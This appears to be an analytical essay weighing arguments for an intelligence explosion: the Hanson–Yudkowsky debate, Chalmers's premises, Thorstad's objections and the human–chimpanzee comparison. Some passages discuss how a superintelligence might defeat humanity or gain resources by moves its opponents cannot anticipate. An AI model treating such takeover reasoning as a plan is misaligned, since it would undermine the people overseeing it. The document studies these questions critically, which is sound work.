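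In tic-tac-toe, a ten-year-old who has learned the right replies will draw with a superintelligence every time, even if the superintelligence is better at almost everything else. The game always ends in a draw when neither player makes a mistake, and it is small enough that a child can learn to avoid mistakes.

Intelligence doesn't help a roulette player who can only choose numbers. A European wheel has 37 pockets and a bet on a single number pays 35 to 1, so on average the player loses 1/37 of every stake, or about 2.7%, whichever number they choose. A genius who makes a thousand $10 bets this way can expect to lose about $270, the same as everyone else. But in 1961 the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon took a wearable computer to Las Vegas. It timed the ball and the wheel and predicted roughly where the ball would land, which by Thorp's account gave them an expected gain of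 44%. Anyone who had predicted that intelligence couldn't help at roulette would have been wrong, because they would have assumed that players could only choose numbers.

In chess, the result depends on how many pieces the master gives up. A missing pawn will hardly matter against a beginner, but a master with only a king can't win, because a lone king can't give checkmate. A strong chess engine playing without its queen should lose to another strong engine, but it can still beat many amateurs, because they keep making mistakes. In 2025 Järviniemi wrote about how addictive it is to play one such engine, LeelaQueenOdds, in a piece that appears in Gwern Branwen's *'AI chess' directory*. A forecaster therefore has to weigh the handicap against the difference in skill, not just know which player is smarter.

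A new superintelligence would start with a handicap, since people would own the factories, power stations and data centers. We can't tell from the chess comparison whether this handicap is more like a missing pawn or a missing queen.

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, which turn the gap between two players' ratings into an expected score: a player rated 400 points higher should score about 91%, counting a draw as half a win. apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (2025) quotes a story by Yudkowsky in which a character called Tessa explains that this single gap is a simplification. There are "lots of small skill-difference arrows" that point mostly the same way, weighted by the positions the two players are likely to reach. A rating is therefore reliable for positions like those in the games that produced it. Those games rarely start with a queen missing,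 and they don't test the ability to persuade a government or run a factory. Nobody has a rating for those abilities that could be extended to a superintelligence.

*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) usefully distinguishes between the board and the world around it. A novice can't keep all of a chess program's strategies in mind, but knows that the program won't upset the board. A superintelligence might do the equivalent of upsetting the board, as Thorp and Shannon did at the roulette table, and its opponents can't prepare for a move that nobody has thought of. This makes their defeat easier to imagine but weakens the prediction of it, because nobody can show that a position is winnable without a complete list of the rules.

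Another limit of the chess argument is that Elo ratings are relative. They predict who will beat whom, but not how long anyone will take to solve a hard problem. Kasparov could beat almost everyone and still be far from working out perfect play. The argument applies fairly well, given its assumptions, if a superintelligence competes with people for control of something. But an AI trying to design better AI has no weaker opponent whose mistakes it can exploit. How fast it succeeds depends on how hard the problem is, which we can't infer from people being worse at it.

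### The weak inside view

In November 2008, during the debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky set out how much he thought a forecaster could get from reasoning about causes without detailed figures. Hanson had suggested at a conference in Oxford that they check whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted past growth curves. This surprised Yudkowsky, because it had never occurred to him that his view ought to produce numbers. He divided problems into three classes, each with its own method:

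- Some problems consist of parts that engineers can predict precisely. They could plot the course of the first moon rocket before its launch, although nobody had ever flown there. He called this the strong inside view.
- Some problems resemble many earlier ones, and planners are usually too optimistic about them. A family that wants to know how long a new kitchen will take should ask how long other people's kitchens took. This is the outside view.
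- Some problems are new, and the causes at work have themselves changed. Here he recommended the weak inside view, which means picturing the causes and drawing only "loose, qualitative conclusions", and only where the support for one side is lopsided.

Yudkowsky put self-improving AI in the last class. He thought the outside view fails there because people end up arguing about which past cases count as similar. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, parodies such arguments, long known as "reference class tennis". In the parody, one side says AI progress will be slow because it is an economic change like farming, the other says it will be fast because it is an evolutionary step like the one from chimpanzees to humans, and someone eventually argues that it will be slow because AI comes in a hard metal case, like a turtle.

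Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He argued that human thought was one of the main causes of this trend, and that all the statistics reflected the work of engineers whose brain cells ran at the same speed. If better-designed minds that ran a million times faster replaced those engineers, progress ought to speed up. He didn't say by how much or whether growth would still be exponential, and he allowed that computing might quickly reach the limits of physics and stop there. But he said he would be indignant if the faster minds made slower progress than human engineers.

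Scott Alexander recounts on Astral Codex Ten that Yudkowsky later posed the same idea as a question for the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected Moore's law to hold even after superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky asked whether minds running a million times faster than ours, which could do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips. If thinking were the only thing that took time, they would need about 47 seconds. Alexander adds that at such speeds, inputs other than thinking would limit the pace of progress.

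It's hard to disagree that making engineers a million times faster would speed up progress, but the weak inside view, by Yudkowsky's own account, gives no figure for how much. A year and a half could shrink to 47 seconds or to seventeen months, and only something much closer to 47 seconds would count as a Singularity. The argument also covers only what the fast engineers would do if they existed, so somebody who doubts that they ever will can accept all of it.

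In a post from early December, Yudkowsky drew a bolder conclusion. He repeated that no mathematics could predict the course of a fast takeoff, but summed up his qualitative prediction as "AI go FOOM". He reasoned that self-improving AI would either be so slow that it got stuck or so fast that people couldn't follow it, and that it would be a strange coincidence if its pace suited human observers.

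Hanson answered with the example of a business plan. A company studies many models of demand for its product and finds that they fall into two groups. In the slow group its investors lose a million dollars, and in the fast group they soon make billions. If the profit would be $5 billion, even a 0.1% chance of the fast group is worth $5 million on average, so the investment looks like a bargain. Investors rightly distrust such plans, because very few million-dollar investments have made billions. Yudkowsky cited Microsoft and Google as exceptions. Hanson replied that finding models in which something explodes is little evidence that it will, though he didn't deny that some things do.

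The weak inside view has hardly any record of its own. Yudkowsky thought it would be interesting to look at past cases where it had clashed with a simple extrapolation, but he couldn't think of one. His best example of something new was the first molecule that copied itself, which he said appeared after about nine billion years without one. No trend would have led anyone to expect it, but he admitted that without hindsight he wouldn't have guessed what it would lead to either. It is therefore a good example of the outside view failing, but it isn't evidence that the weak inside view would have succeeded. In a later online discussion, one commenter doubted that the method did much better than chance when the other two weren't available. Another wanted a list of past questions, with the answer each style of reasoning had given and what had actually happened, but the debate gives no sign that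 anyone had made one.

### Abstractions with a record and without

Hanson thought forecasters were always choosing among abstractions, which leave out some details to bring out others, so he rejected the choice between superficial analogies and inside views. Details such as a hammer's length and the weight of its head are enough to work out how hard it will strike, but to see why it's dangerous to hold in a thunderstorm, it's more useful to know that it's long and conducts electricity. Neither description is deeper. For the arrival of AI, Hanson preferred the abstractions that economists use to study innovation and growth, including the growth record behind his own forecast, because thousands of researchers had spent decades trying them out on other cases.

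Yudkowsky replied that it matters where an abstraction comes from. Someone who knows that other people died after drinking hemlock can predict that it will kill Socrates. Someone who knows that hemlock contains coniine, which stops nerves from controlling muscles, can predict his death even if nobody has ever drunk hemlock. This explains well what a mechanism adds, but chemists can study coniine in a laboratory, and Yudkowsky's central abstraction, optimization, had not been studied in any comparable way.

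In *Test Near, Apply Far*, a post from 3 December, Hanson turned this into a rule. He wrote that new mechanisms and theories are far too easy to invent, so people should test them on nearby things they know a lot about before applying them to distant ones. For example, if an astronomer proposed a new kind of matter to explain the vast voids in the distant universe, other astronomers would want to know where they could find or make some closer to home before trusting the idea. Hanson had demanded less of his own forecast of sudden growth, for which a sketchy account was enough. Such an account is easy to produce, although it does show that its author has thought about causes.

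Yudkowsky asked which abstractions an observer could have tested before human intelligence appeared and then used to predict its effects. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to predict them well. Hanson's rule of relying on tested abstractions can therefore leave people with no good forecast for the events that would change the world most, though lacking a forecast doesn't make an untested theory more reliable.

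Yudkowsky answered in full the next day in *Underconstrained Abstractions*. He argued that a good record may not justify trusting the part of an abstraction that matters, because several abstractions can fit the same record. His example was an economic theory in which new ideas come from combining three old ones. Ten ideas make 120 possible combinations, a hundred make 161,700 and a thousand make more than 166 million, so people soon have far more ideas than they can explore. From then on, the theory depends only on ideas outnumbering the people available to explore them. Any other theory with that feature would fit the history equally well, so the history can't confirm that new ideas come from combining three old ones.

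Moore's law has the same problem. The record fits the claim that chips improve with time, but it also fits the claims that they improve because companies spend more on factories and research, or that they improve with the amount of thinking researchers do. Time, spending and research all increased together for fifty years, so it made little difference which claim a forecaster chose. The claims would lead to very different forecasts if the researchers were software running on the newest chips.

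Yudkowsky then asked Hanson to suppose that computers had been able to run human-equivalent researchers since 1970. He asked whether Moore's law would have gone faster, and which well-tested abstraction gave the answer. Hanson pointed to his paper that applied one of the simplest standard growth models to workers that run on computers. Yudkowsky objected that the workers in the model became cheaper over time but never faster than people. Hanson explained that economists normally start with a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, training and speed. Yudkowsky answered with the old joke among software managers that nine women can't have a baby in one month. A hundred times as many researchers may achieve much less than the original number would in a hundred times as long. Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat speed differently.

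This was probably the most productive exchange in the dispute. Economists had good reason to combine the number of workers and their speed of thought into one quantity, because all the workers they studied thought at roughly human speed and the data couldn't separate the two. Thousands of researchers could use this abstraction for decades without learning how well it would apply to much faster workers. Yudkowsky had found a real gap in the well-tested theory, but he hadn't shown that his own ideas could fill it. When he argued that natural selection had not run into diminishing returns on brain size, Hanson asked whether anyone had published the finding. Yudkowsky didn't know of anyone who had looked into it. He relied partly on the fact that a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which Hanson thought was far too little evidence.

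Thirteen years later, Yudkowsky returned to these arguments in a published conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo argued that Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on one powerful abstraction, recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky accepted that in 2008 he had concentrated on the most interesting way AI could become powerful and on the best answer to Hanson's objections. He had missed the more boring way that developers found, which was to use enormous numbers of chips. He described his old argument as correct but about the wrong subject. Ngo replied that it also needed an unstated premise, that nothing else would make the abstraction much less relevant, and that including this premise made the argument incorrect. Yudkowsky agreed and said that people should learn to state such premises out loud.

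The weak inside view is especially prone to this mistake. A forecaster judges which way the causes he knows about will push the outcome, but he can't account for a cause that hasn't occurred to him. An overlooked cause can also count against the sceptics. Yudkowsky thinks the one he missed in 2008 made AI progress faster than Hanson expected, without any self-improving AI.

Ngo also asked what expected utility, the theory behind Yudkowsky's predictions, had got right in advance. The theory describes agents as weighing how much they want each outcome against how likely it is. Ngo thought that such a fundamental theory should have produced successful new predictions about people or evolution. Yudkowsky replied that its predictions come true constantly but seem too obvious to count. For example, when a government bans one way of making money, people who want money look for another. Ngo answered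 that clever people have often overestimated how well a theory fits facts they already knew, and that testing it on new facts is almost the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky said he would love to have a theory with a record of passing such tests. Because he didn't have one, he said, he was like someone lost in a forest who has worked out roughly which way is north but shouldn't walk as confidently as if he had a map.

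## Arguments that leave the method of improvement open

About a decade before Yudkowsky said that people should state their premises out loud, the philosopher David Chalmers had tried to do so for the intelligence explosion. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wrote the reasoning out in numbered steps, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong. In plain words, the argument is:

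1. Within centuries there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is such AI, then AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will follow within decades.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, then superintelligence will follow within decades.
4. Therefore there will be superintelligence within a few centuries.

Chalmers calls the premises the equivalence, extension and amplification premises. He defines a superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

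Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to every line of his argument. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using a capacity they have to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. He didn't want the word to cover everything that might prevent superintelligence, because the conclusion would then be almost trivial. But he admits in a footnote that the boundary is unclear. A permanent energy shortage, for example, could count as a defeater, or it could mean that AI never had the capacity to design its successor. In the first case the argument survives, but in the second one of its premises is false.

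Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it, or simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to do it faster because they have some. He says that neither argument shows how human-level AI will come about. He mentions emulation, artificial evolution, machine learning and direct programming as possible methods, and doubts only direct programming.

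### A method that people can extend

The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a method of building AI that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces human-level AI, then by definition people will soon be able to produce more intelligent AI. The remaining question is whether the method that produces human-level AI will be extendible.

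Some methods of creating intelligence are not extendible, meaning that improving the method doesn't lead to more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but as Chalmers points out, getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because beyond a certain point a better emulation is just a more faithful copy. He thinks programs, learning algorithms and artificial evolution are extendible, since developers can nearly always find something to improve. If emulation came first, researchers could run the emulated brains on faster hardware, or in large groups, and set them to look for an extendible method.

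In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) expected superhuman AI within thirty or forty years, but no runaway growth. He questioned Chalmers's remark that people who produce an AI by machine learning will probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm, since progress in learning algorithms had been neither especially fast nor easy. He also argued that being intelligent at a task is different from being able to improve your intelligence at it. Deep learning systems had become much better at recognising speech, but this had done nothing to improve deep learning itself, and researchers still had to make those improvements.

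The extension premise doesn't require AI to improve itself. Chalmers wrote that "we" would improve the algorithm. Walsh himself attributes the recent gains largely to bigger data sets and deeper networks. That fairly describes an extendible method, since developers can keep adding data and chips even if nobody finds a better algorithm. Yudkowsky later admitted he had overlooked this boring route.

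Walsh's distinction matters more for the amplification premise, which requires machines to design their own successors. Yampolskiy (2017) thought the objection based on this distinction was probably Walsh's strongest, but replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* that a system better than people in every domain would also be better at AI research. His reply is true by definition, but it covers only systems that already surpass people at everything. An AI could be better than everyone at most kinds of reasoning and still be mediocre at designing AI.

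Another critic, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 response to 26 commentaries, that a small extension is enough, because the method only has to take AI from the human level to just above it. He expected more intelligent systems to keep devising new methods because of their greater intelligence, and didn't expect any single method to lead all the way to superintelligence. The extendible method therefore doesn't support the amplification premise, which has to account for by far the largest gains, so Chalmers needs some other reason to expect them.

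### Proportionate gains

His reason is that each machine could repeat what its designer did. If people build an AI 10% more intelligent than the best human designer, and each AI designs another 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th AI will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the human designer. Chalmers suggests that this sort of multiple might count as superintelligence.

The pattern continues only if a more intelligent machine is also a correspondingly better designer. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He describes it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. It would be enough for the thesis to hold for one class of systems that people can build, one size of gain, and perhaps a hundred steps.

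If the gains shrink, machines can keep improving forever without passing a fixed level of intelligence. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the second is 5% more intelligent than the first, the third is 2.5% more intelligent than the second, and the gain keeps halving. No machine in the series will ever be 22% more intelligent than the human designer. Walsh gives a similar example, in which an AI improves itself infinitely many times but never exceeds twice its original intelligence.

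Yampolskiy answered that shrinking gains can also add up without limit. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on eventually passes every number, even though each term is smaller than the one before. However, it grows so slowly that it takes about 10⁴³ terms to reach 100. Machines that improved like this could keep improving without limit, but they would not reach superintelligence within decades unless each generation took almost no time.

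McDermott thought the argument was unsound because the gains could shrink. Chalmers replied that he had defined each new generation as an improvement of at least a fixed size, so a series of ever smaller gains doesn't meet the definition. This keeps the argument valid, but a critic can still doubt that the next generation, defined this way, will ever exist.

In support of the thesis, Chalmers wrote that even among humans, small differences in design capacity seem to lead to large differences in what people design. For example, Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes this argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argues that Turing is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, and that a high return at one moment is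 little evidence that returns will stay high. He also points out that some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent machines, so the example is about design capacity rather than intelligence. I think his strongest objection is that it's not obvious that the systems Turing designed had any design capacity of their own.

 The proportionality thesis requires every machine to be a better designer than the one before, and Turing's machines designed nothing.

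In 2012 Chalmers said he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since the success of his arguments might depend largely on it. He also offered a fallback in case AI reached a limit on how clever its algorithms could be. He thought a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project would be about as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. This argument relies on greater speed and numbers instead of greater intelligence, so it doesn't need the proportionality thesis, but it needs a great deal of hardware.

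### Whether the argument needs a technique

Chalmers can leave the technique open in the extension premise because he can consider the known candidates one at a time. If machine learning produces AI, people can extend it, and if emulation does, it will probably help them find a method they can extend. A critic would have to name a method that people couldn't extend and that wouldn't help them find one they could. Chalmers can't go through the candidates for the amplification premise, because machines that don't exist yet would invent those methods. Good was in the same position when he declined to guess what principles his later machines would use.

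A parody of Good's argument shows the difficulty. Chalmers based it on a comparison suggested by a teacher in the audience at a discussion in Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is someone whom people have taught to surpass every existing teacher at all kinds of teaching. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers replied that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the brain's limits may shrink the gains.

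This is a good reply, but it uses facts about how teaching works. Pupils' brains are much the same in every generation, and teachers can't rewrite them. Someone who knew only the form of the two arguments couldn't tell which explosion to expect. To expect only one, they would need to know something about AI design that isn't true of teaching, such as that engineers can copy a program, edit it and run it on faster chips. Such facts fall well short of a technique for building superintelligence, but they give a reason to think that AI design escapes the particular limits that hold teachers back, though other limits may remain.

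### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level. He disputes claims about growth, so he leaves the equivalence premise alone and argues mostly against the amplification premise. The hypothesis he attacks is stronger than Chalmers's conclusion, because it requires the intelligence of AI to grow at an accelerating rate, for a sustained period, until it is orders of magnitude above the human level. Thorstad notes that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and he regards even that as too slow for what most authors mean by an explosion. That rate would easily meet Chalmers's standard, which was only "within decades".

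Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. He argues that extraordinary claims, meaning those with a low probability before anyone looks at the arguments, require extraordinary evidence. This applies to the conclusion rather than to any one premise. He also warns against assuming that fast growth will continue, citing world population, which grew so fast in the twentieth century that a 1960 model projected it would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

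In the comments on Nicholas Kruus's *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, one reader asked why the growth would have to be sustained, since a few days of it might be enough. Thorstad answered that brief acceleration would resemble population growth since 1800, which was impressive but wasn't a fundamental break in history. He thinks the alternative, one or a few sudden leaps to superintelligence, is harder to defend and gives up the appeal to recursive self-improvement. The reader was unconvinced, because for him the break comes when humans stop being the most intelligent agents in the world. On that view, the extension premise already implies the break, so the burden of proof is lighter.

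Thorstad's next objection, that good ideas become harder to find, applies directly to the proportionality thesis. He compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back, so the easy ones go first and the rest are harder to catch. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Chip makers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 by putting vastly more people and money into research, even as its productivity fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad adds that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't solve this, because the problems themselves get harder.

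A defender can accept all these figures and ask how fast the difficulty rises compared with the supply of research. Moore's law involved about 21 doublings over that period, so an eighteen-fold fall in productivity means each doubling took roughly 14% more research effort than the one before. If each doubling in the power of AI researchers increased their output by much more than 14%, progress could speed up even though each step was harder than the last. A comment on Kruus's summary makes this argument in general terms. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, agrees that such growth models can explode even when ideas get harder to find, but points out that they describe AI labour becoming cheaper and more plentiful, not more intelligent. They therefore support Chalmers's fallback about speed and numbers better than they support the proportionality thesis.

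The chip figures are a stronger objection to an argument in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom asked readers to suppose that a roughly constant effort had been doubling the capacity of AI systems every eighteen months. If so, each further unit of capacity must have become easier to add as the systems improved, and growth would explode once the systems supplied the effort themselves. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. Bostrom also listed specific ways in which AI might improve quickly, such as learning from the entire Library of Congress. Thorstad finds several of them plausible, but sees no reason to think they would keep working for long enough. Naming these techniques did little to support Bostrom's argument because he didn't estimate how much improvement each would bring.

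Bottlenecks affect the timing in the amplification premise more than the outcome. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process as much as they like but can't speed up the rest, the whole process will run at most ten times faster. Thorstad thinks that mining, building factories and generating power would all be hard to speed up suddenly. He concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion, but his argument shows only that it would slow one down, and Chalmers's timescale of decades allows for that. In the comments on Riley Harris's *Summary against the singularity hypothesis*, another reader objected that the inputs to AI can replace one another to some extent. Developers who run short of data, for instance, can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more.

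Physical limits could make the amplification premise false. Thorstad observes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that they are difficult to power without overheating, and that new chip factories cost billions. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits somewhere, but thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to them. Walsh replies in effect that there is equally little reason to think the limits are far above us. Chalmers's argument is stronger for modest improvements. But his superintelligence has to be as far above the best human as that human is above a mouse, and nobody knows whether physics allows so large a gap.

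Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, and found that exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear gains in performance. He also notes that the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and Thorstad asks anyone who believes this to explain what they mean by intelligence.

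This is a strong objection to forecasts that extend a hardware trend and treat the result as a measure of intelligence. Its effect on the proportionality thesis is less clear, since the thesis relates intelligence to design capacity rather than to hardware. The objection matters to the thesis if each AI makes its successor more intelligent mainly by adding computing power, because every step would then need many times more chips than the last.

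Whether a gain is linear also depends on the scale. Each gain of 400 Elo points multiplies a chess player's expected ratio of points won to points lost by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in that ratio. Thorstad invited his opponents to supply a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and said that nobody had. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has since published one, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. But a defender who relies on it must still explain why task length is a better guide than Elo to an AI's ability to design AI. Chalmers had already written that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. He could only ask for a measure that fits people's intuitive idea of intelligence reasonably well.

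### From superintelligence to a Singularity

If Chalmers's premises are true and nothing defeats them, superintelligence follows, whatever technique produces it. But someone who is fairly confident of each premise can be much less confident of the conclusion. For example, a person who gives the equivalence premise a probability of 80%, and gives each of the two later steps 80% if the step before it has happened, should give superintelligence a probability of only about 51%.

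The repeated steps in the argument have no set duration. If each of the 49 generations in the earlier example takes a year, superintelligence arrives after about half a century, and if each takes a week, it arrives within a year. Chalmers gets "within decades" by separately assuming that the machines will run on much faster hardware than the brain. Ord finds that the generation time strongly affects how an intelligence explosion behaves.

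The argument also doesn't establish whether one project would pull ahead. It applies equally to a single laboratory and to a thousand companies that improve on one another's designs. Chalmers comes closest to the question when he discusses machines that might not want successors. He thinks a singularity might be inevitable if the very first AI above the human level strongly valued creating better AI, but if such an AI came later, other AI systems might be able to stop it.

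Chalmers also has a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence, and it shows how little the argument implies about effects on the world. This version requires a capacity that amplifies itself. Programming ability would qualify if better programmers can write programs that are proportionately better at programming. That capacity would then explode, but other abilities, such as doing science, waging war or being happy, would explode with it only if they were closely enough connected to it. Chalmers suspects that enough of them are to make the result interesting, but calls the strength of these connections an open question. Even a machine with all of these abilities would still need laboratories, factories or people willing to act on its advice, and the premises don't establish that it would have them.

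## Whether cognitive capability is the decisive variable

Chalmers's premises lead to a superintelligent machine but not to a changed world. Proponents usually fill the gap by saying that intelligence is the decisive factor in what people, companies and species achieve. "Decisive" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may be no help with the others. Take a laboratory that wants to find a new antibiotic:

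- Intelligence is necessary if the laboratory will never find one without people who can think about chemistry.
- It is sufficient if clever chemists would find one whatever else they had or lacked.
- It is the scarcest input if the equipment stands idle for want of ideas, so that one more chemist would speed up the work more than one more machine.
- It is the source of the other inputs if chemists who lack equipment can think of a way to get it, for example by persuading an investor or building it themselves.

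Almost nobody disputes that the Singularity requires a rise in cognitive capability, because it is by definition a transition to machines more intelligent than people. Intelligence is not literally sufficient, since even the most intelligent program can do nothing on a computer without electricity. But people come close to assuming it is sufficient when they argue that an AI would defeat humanity as a chess master defeats a weaker player, without asking what resources the AI would start with.

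Forecasts of rapid growth usually assume that intelligence is scarce. Forethought's forecast of a century of progress in a decade assumes that research effort is scarce now and would stay scarce long enough for that progress to happen, even as AI supplied more of it. Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles every week or two assumes something similar about human labour in general, including physical work. But scarcity depends on what else is available. Once a laboratory has enough chemists to keep every machine busy, another chemist adds almost nothing, and a world full of AI researchers might likewise run short of experiments.

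Yudkowsky's argument requires intelligence to be the source of the other inputs. I think this is the most interesting of the four claims because it would answer the objection that an AI would have no money, weapons or hands.

### Guns, money and faster minds

In MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that cognitive capability is the decisive variable. He looks back five million years, to a world where predators had claws, prey had shells and venom, and neither side ever won for good. The ancestors of humans had soft fingers and no armour, and their bodies couldn't produce steel or get hot enough to melt metal. Anyone watching would have thought it absurd that such animals might one day edit DNA. Yudkowsky argues that people who say intelligence is no match for a gun forget that humans had to invent guns, and that people who ask where an AI would get money forget that the first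 humans had none.

This is a good reply to someone who thinks an AI can do nothing until a programmer builds it a body. But it describes what a whole species did over a very long time, and a clever person facing a gun doesn't have that long. An AI that earned money would have one advantage over the first humans, because it could buy what it couldn't make. Bees won't sell honey for an electronic payment, as Yudkowsky says, but people will. The AI's disadvantage would be that nearly everything it might want already belongs to somebody, who can refuse to sell.

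Yudkowsky also uses the word "intelligence" very broadly. When people tell him that success takes more than intelligence, he answers that charisma comes from the brain too, not the kidneys. If everything a brain does counts as intelligence, it's unsurprising that technology comes from intelligence. But then we can't infer that an AI has charisma from its skill at mathematics.

Yudkowsky expected readers to balk at the idea that one process could deliver a trip to Mars, a unified theory of physics, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and cures for obesity, cancer and ageing. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Of the items on Yudkowsky's list, the proof comes closest to requiring only thought, since it needs no rockets or patients.

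Proponents add that digital minds could have far more cognitive capability than any person. *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, lists the advantages of software over brains. For example, a program can spread to as much hardware as its owner can buy, and its owner can copy it in moments, while a new human expert takes decades to raise and train. Neurons are also so slow that a brain can't quickly carry out a computation of more than about a hundred sequential steps, a limit that computers don't share.

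Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* estimates how much faster thought could get. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which at room temperature is physically enough for at most about 7 × 10²¹ of the simplest irreversible operations each second. If a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses and each is active about once a second, that is 70 million operations per activation. A machine using the same power could therefore run a million times faster and still have about 70 operations for each activation. This shows that physics permits the speed, not that engineers can reach it, and it applies only to thinking that doesn't have to wait for the outside world.

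Yudkowsky thinks extra computing power would help least if used for more minds, more if used for larger or faster ones, and most if used for better-designed ones. A fast processor can do the work of several slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but the reverse isn't always true. *Superintelligence 5*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, similarly notes that extra minds help only if they can divide the task, and that communicating takes effort. Yudkowsky's evidence for the importance of design is computer chess, where modern programs on ten-year-old computers beat ten-year-old programs on modern ones. He admits that parts of the ranking involve "considerable handwaving". Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) also separates an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence, and the evidence for the first is much more solid because physicists can measure the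 speed of a signal.

### Humans and chimpanzees

For the claim that better minds bring power, the usual evidence is the comparison with chimpanzees. The human brain is about three times the size expected of a primate with our body weight. Put as an argument, the comparison goes like this:

1. Human brains differ fairly modestly from chimpanzee brains.
2. Humans have vastly more power over the world than chimpanzees do.
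3. The difference in brains explains the difference in power.
4. Therefore a fairly modest improvement in a mind can bring a vast increase in power, and AI that improved on human minds to the same degree might gain as much power over people.

Yudkowsky attributes the difference mostly to better algorithms in the brain and only partly to its size. He argues that if evolution could have made a human by enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, it would have done so much sooner. He also says that no number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual output, so he thinks Hanson was wrong to imagine a future with many more minds of human quality instead of better ones.

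Like a million chimpanzees, a million people who had grown up without language, schools or anyone to copy would never write a physics textbook, even though they would have human brains.

Hanson takes this view in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, where he said he was deferring to the research on what makes humans unusual. As he reads it, an individual human without culture isn't much better than a chimpanzee. Humans took off because they became able to accumulate inventions across generations. A person does this mainly by sitting next to somebody, watching what they do and copying it. That takes good observation, an ability to map another body's movements onto one's own, and fine control of the hands. Chimpanzees fall slightly short on each, and they can't make such distinct sounds. Hanson thinks modest improvements of this kind carried humans over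 a threshold, with no large change in the brain's architecture.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich defended a fuller version in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his cases is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate cakes made from a fern called nardoo. Burke and Wills ate it too, but they didn't know how to make it safe, and they wasted away and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers were as intelligent as the Yandruwandha, but they hadn't learned what they needed to know to survive in that desert.

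Henrich also draws on an experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, who in 2007 gave the same tests to chimpanzees and to children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause. They did roughly twice as well on social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone else. This fits the cultural explanation well, although the evidence would be stronger if the experiment had tested human adults, since the brain is far from fully developed at two and a half.

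Culture can't be the whole explanation either. People have raised chimpanzees in human homes, and the chimpanzees did not develop human-level abilities. Hanson mentioned some remarkable successes in teaching them, but agreed that they still seemed to lack something. If achievement is something like individual ability multiplied by inherited knowledge, it can't be divided into a share due to each. Suppose a human has three times a chimpanzee's ability and a thousand times its inherited knowledge. The human then achieves 3,000 times as much, but the thousandfold difference in knowledge might never have arisen without the threefold difference in ability.

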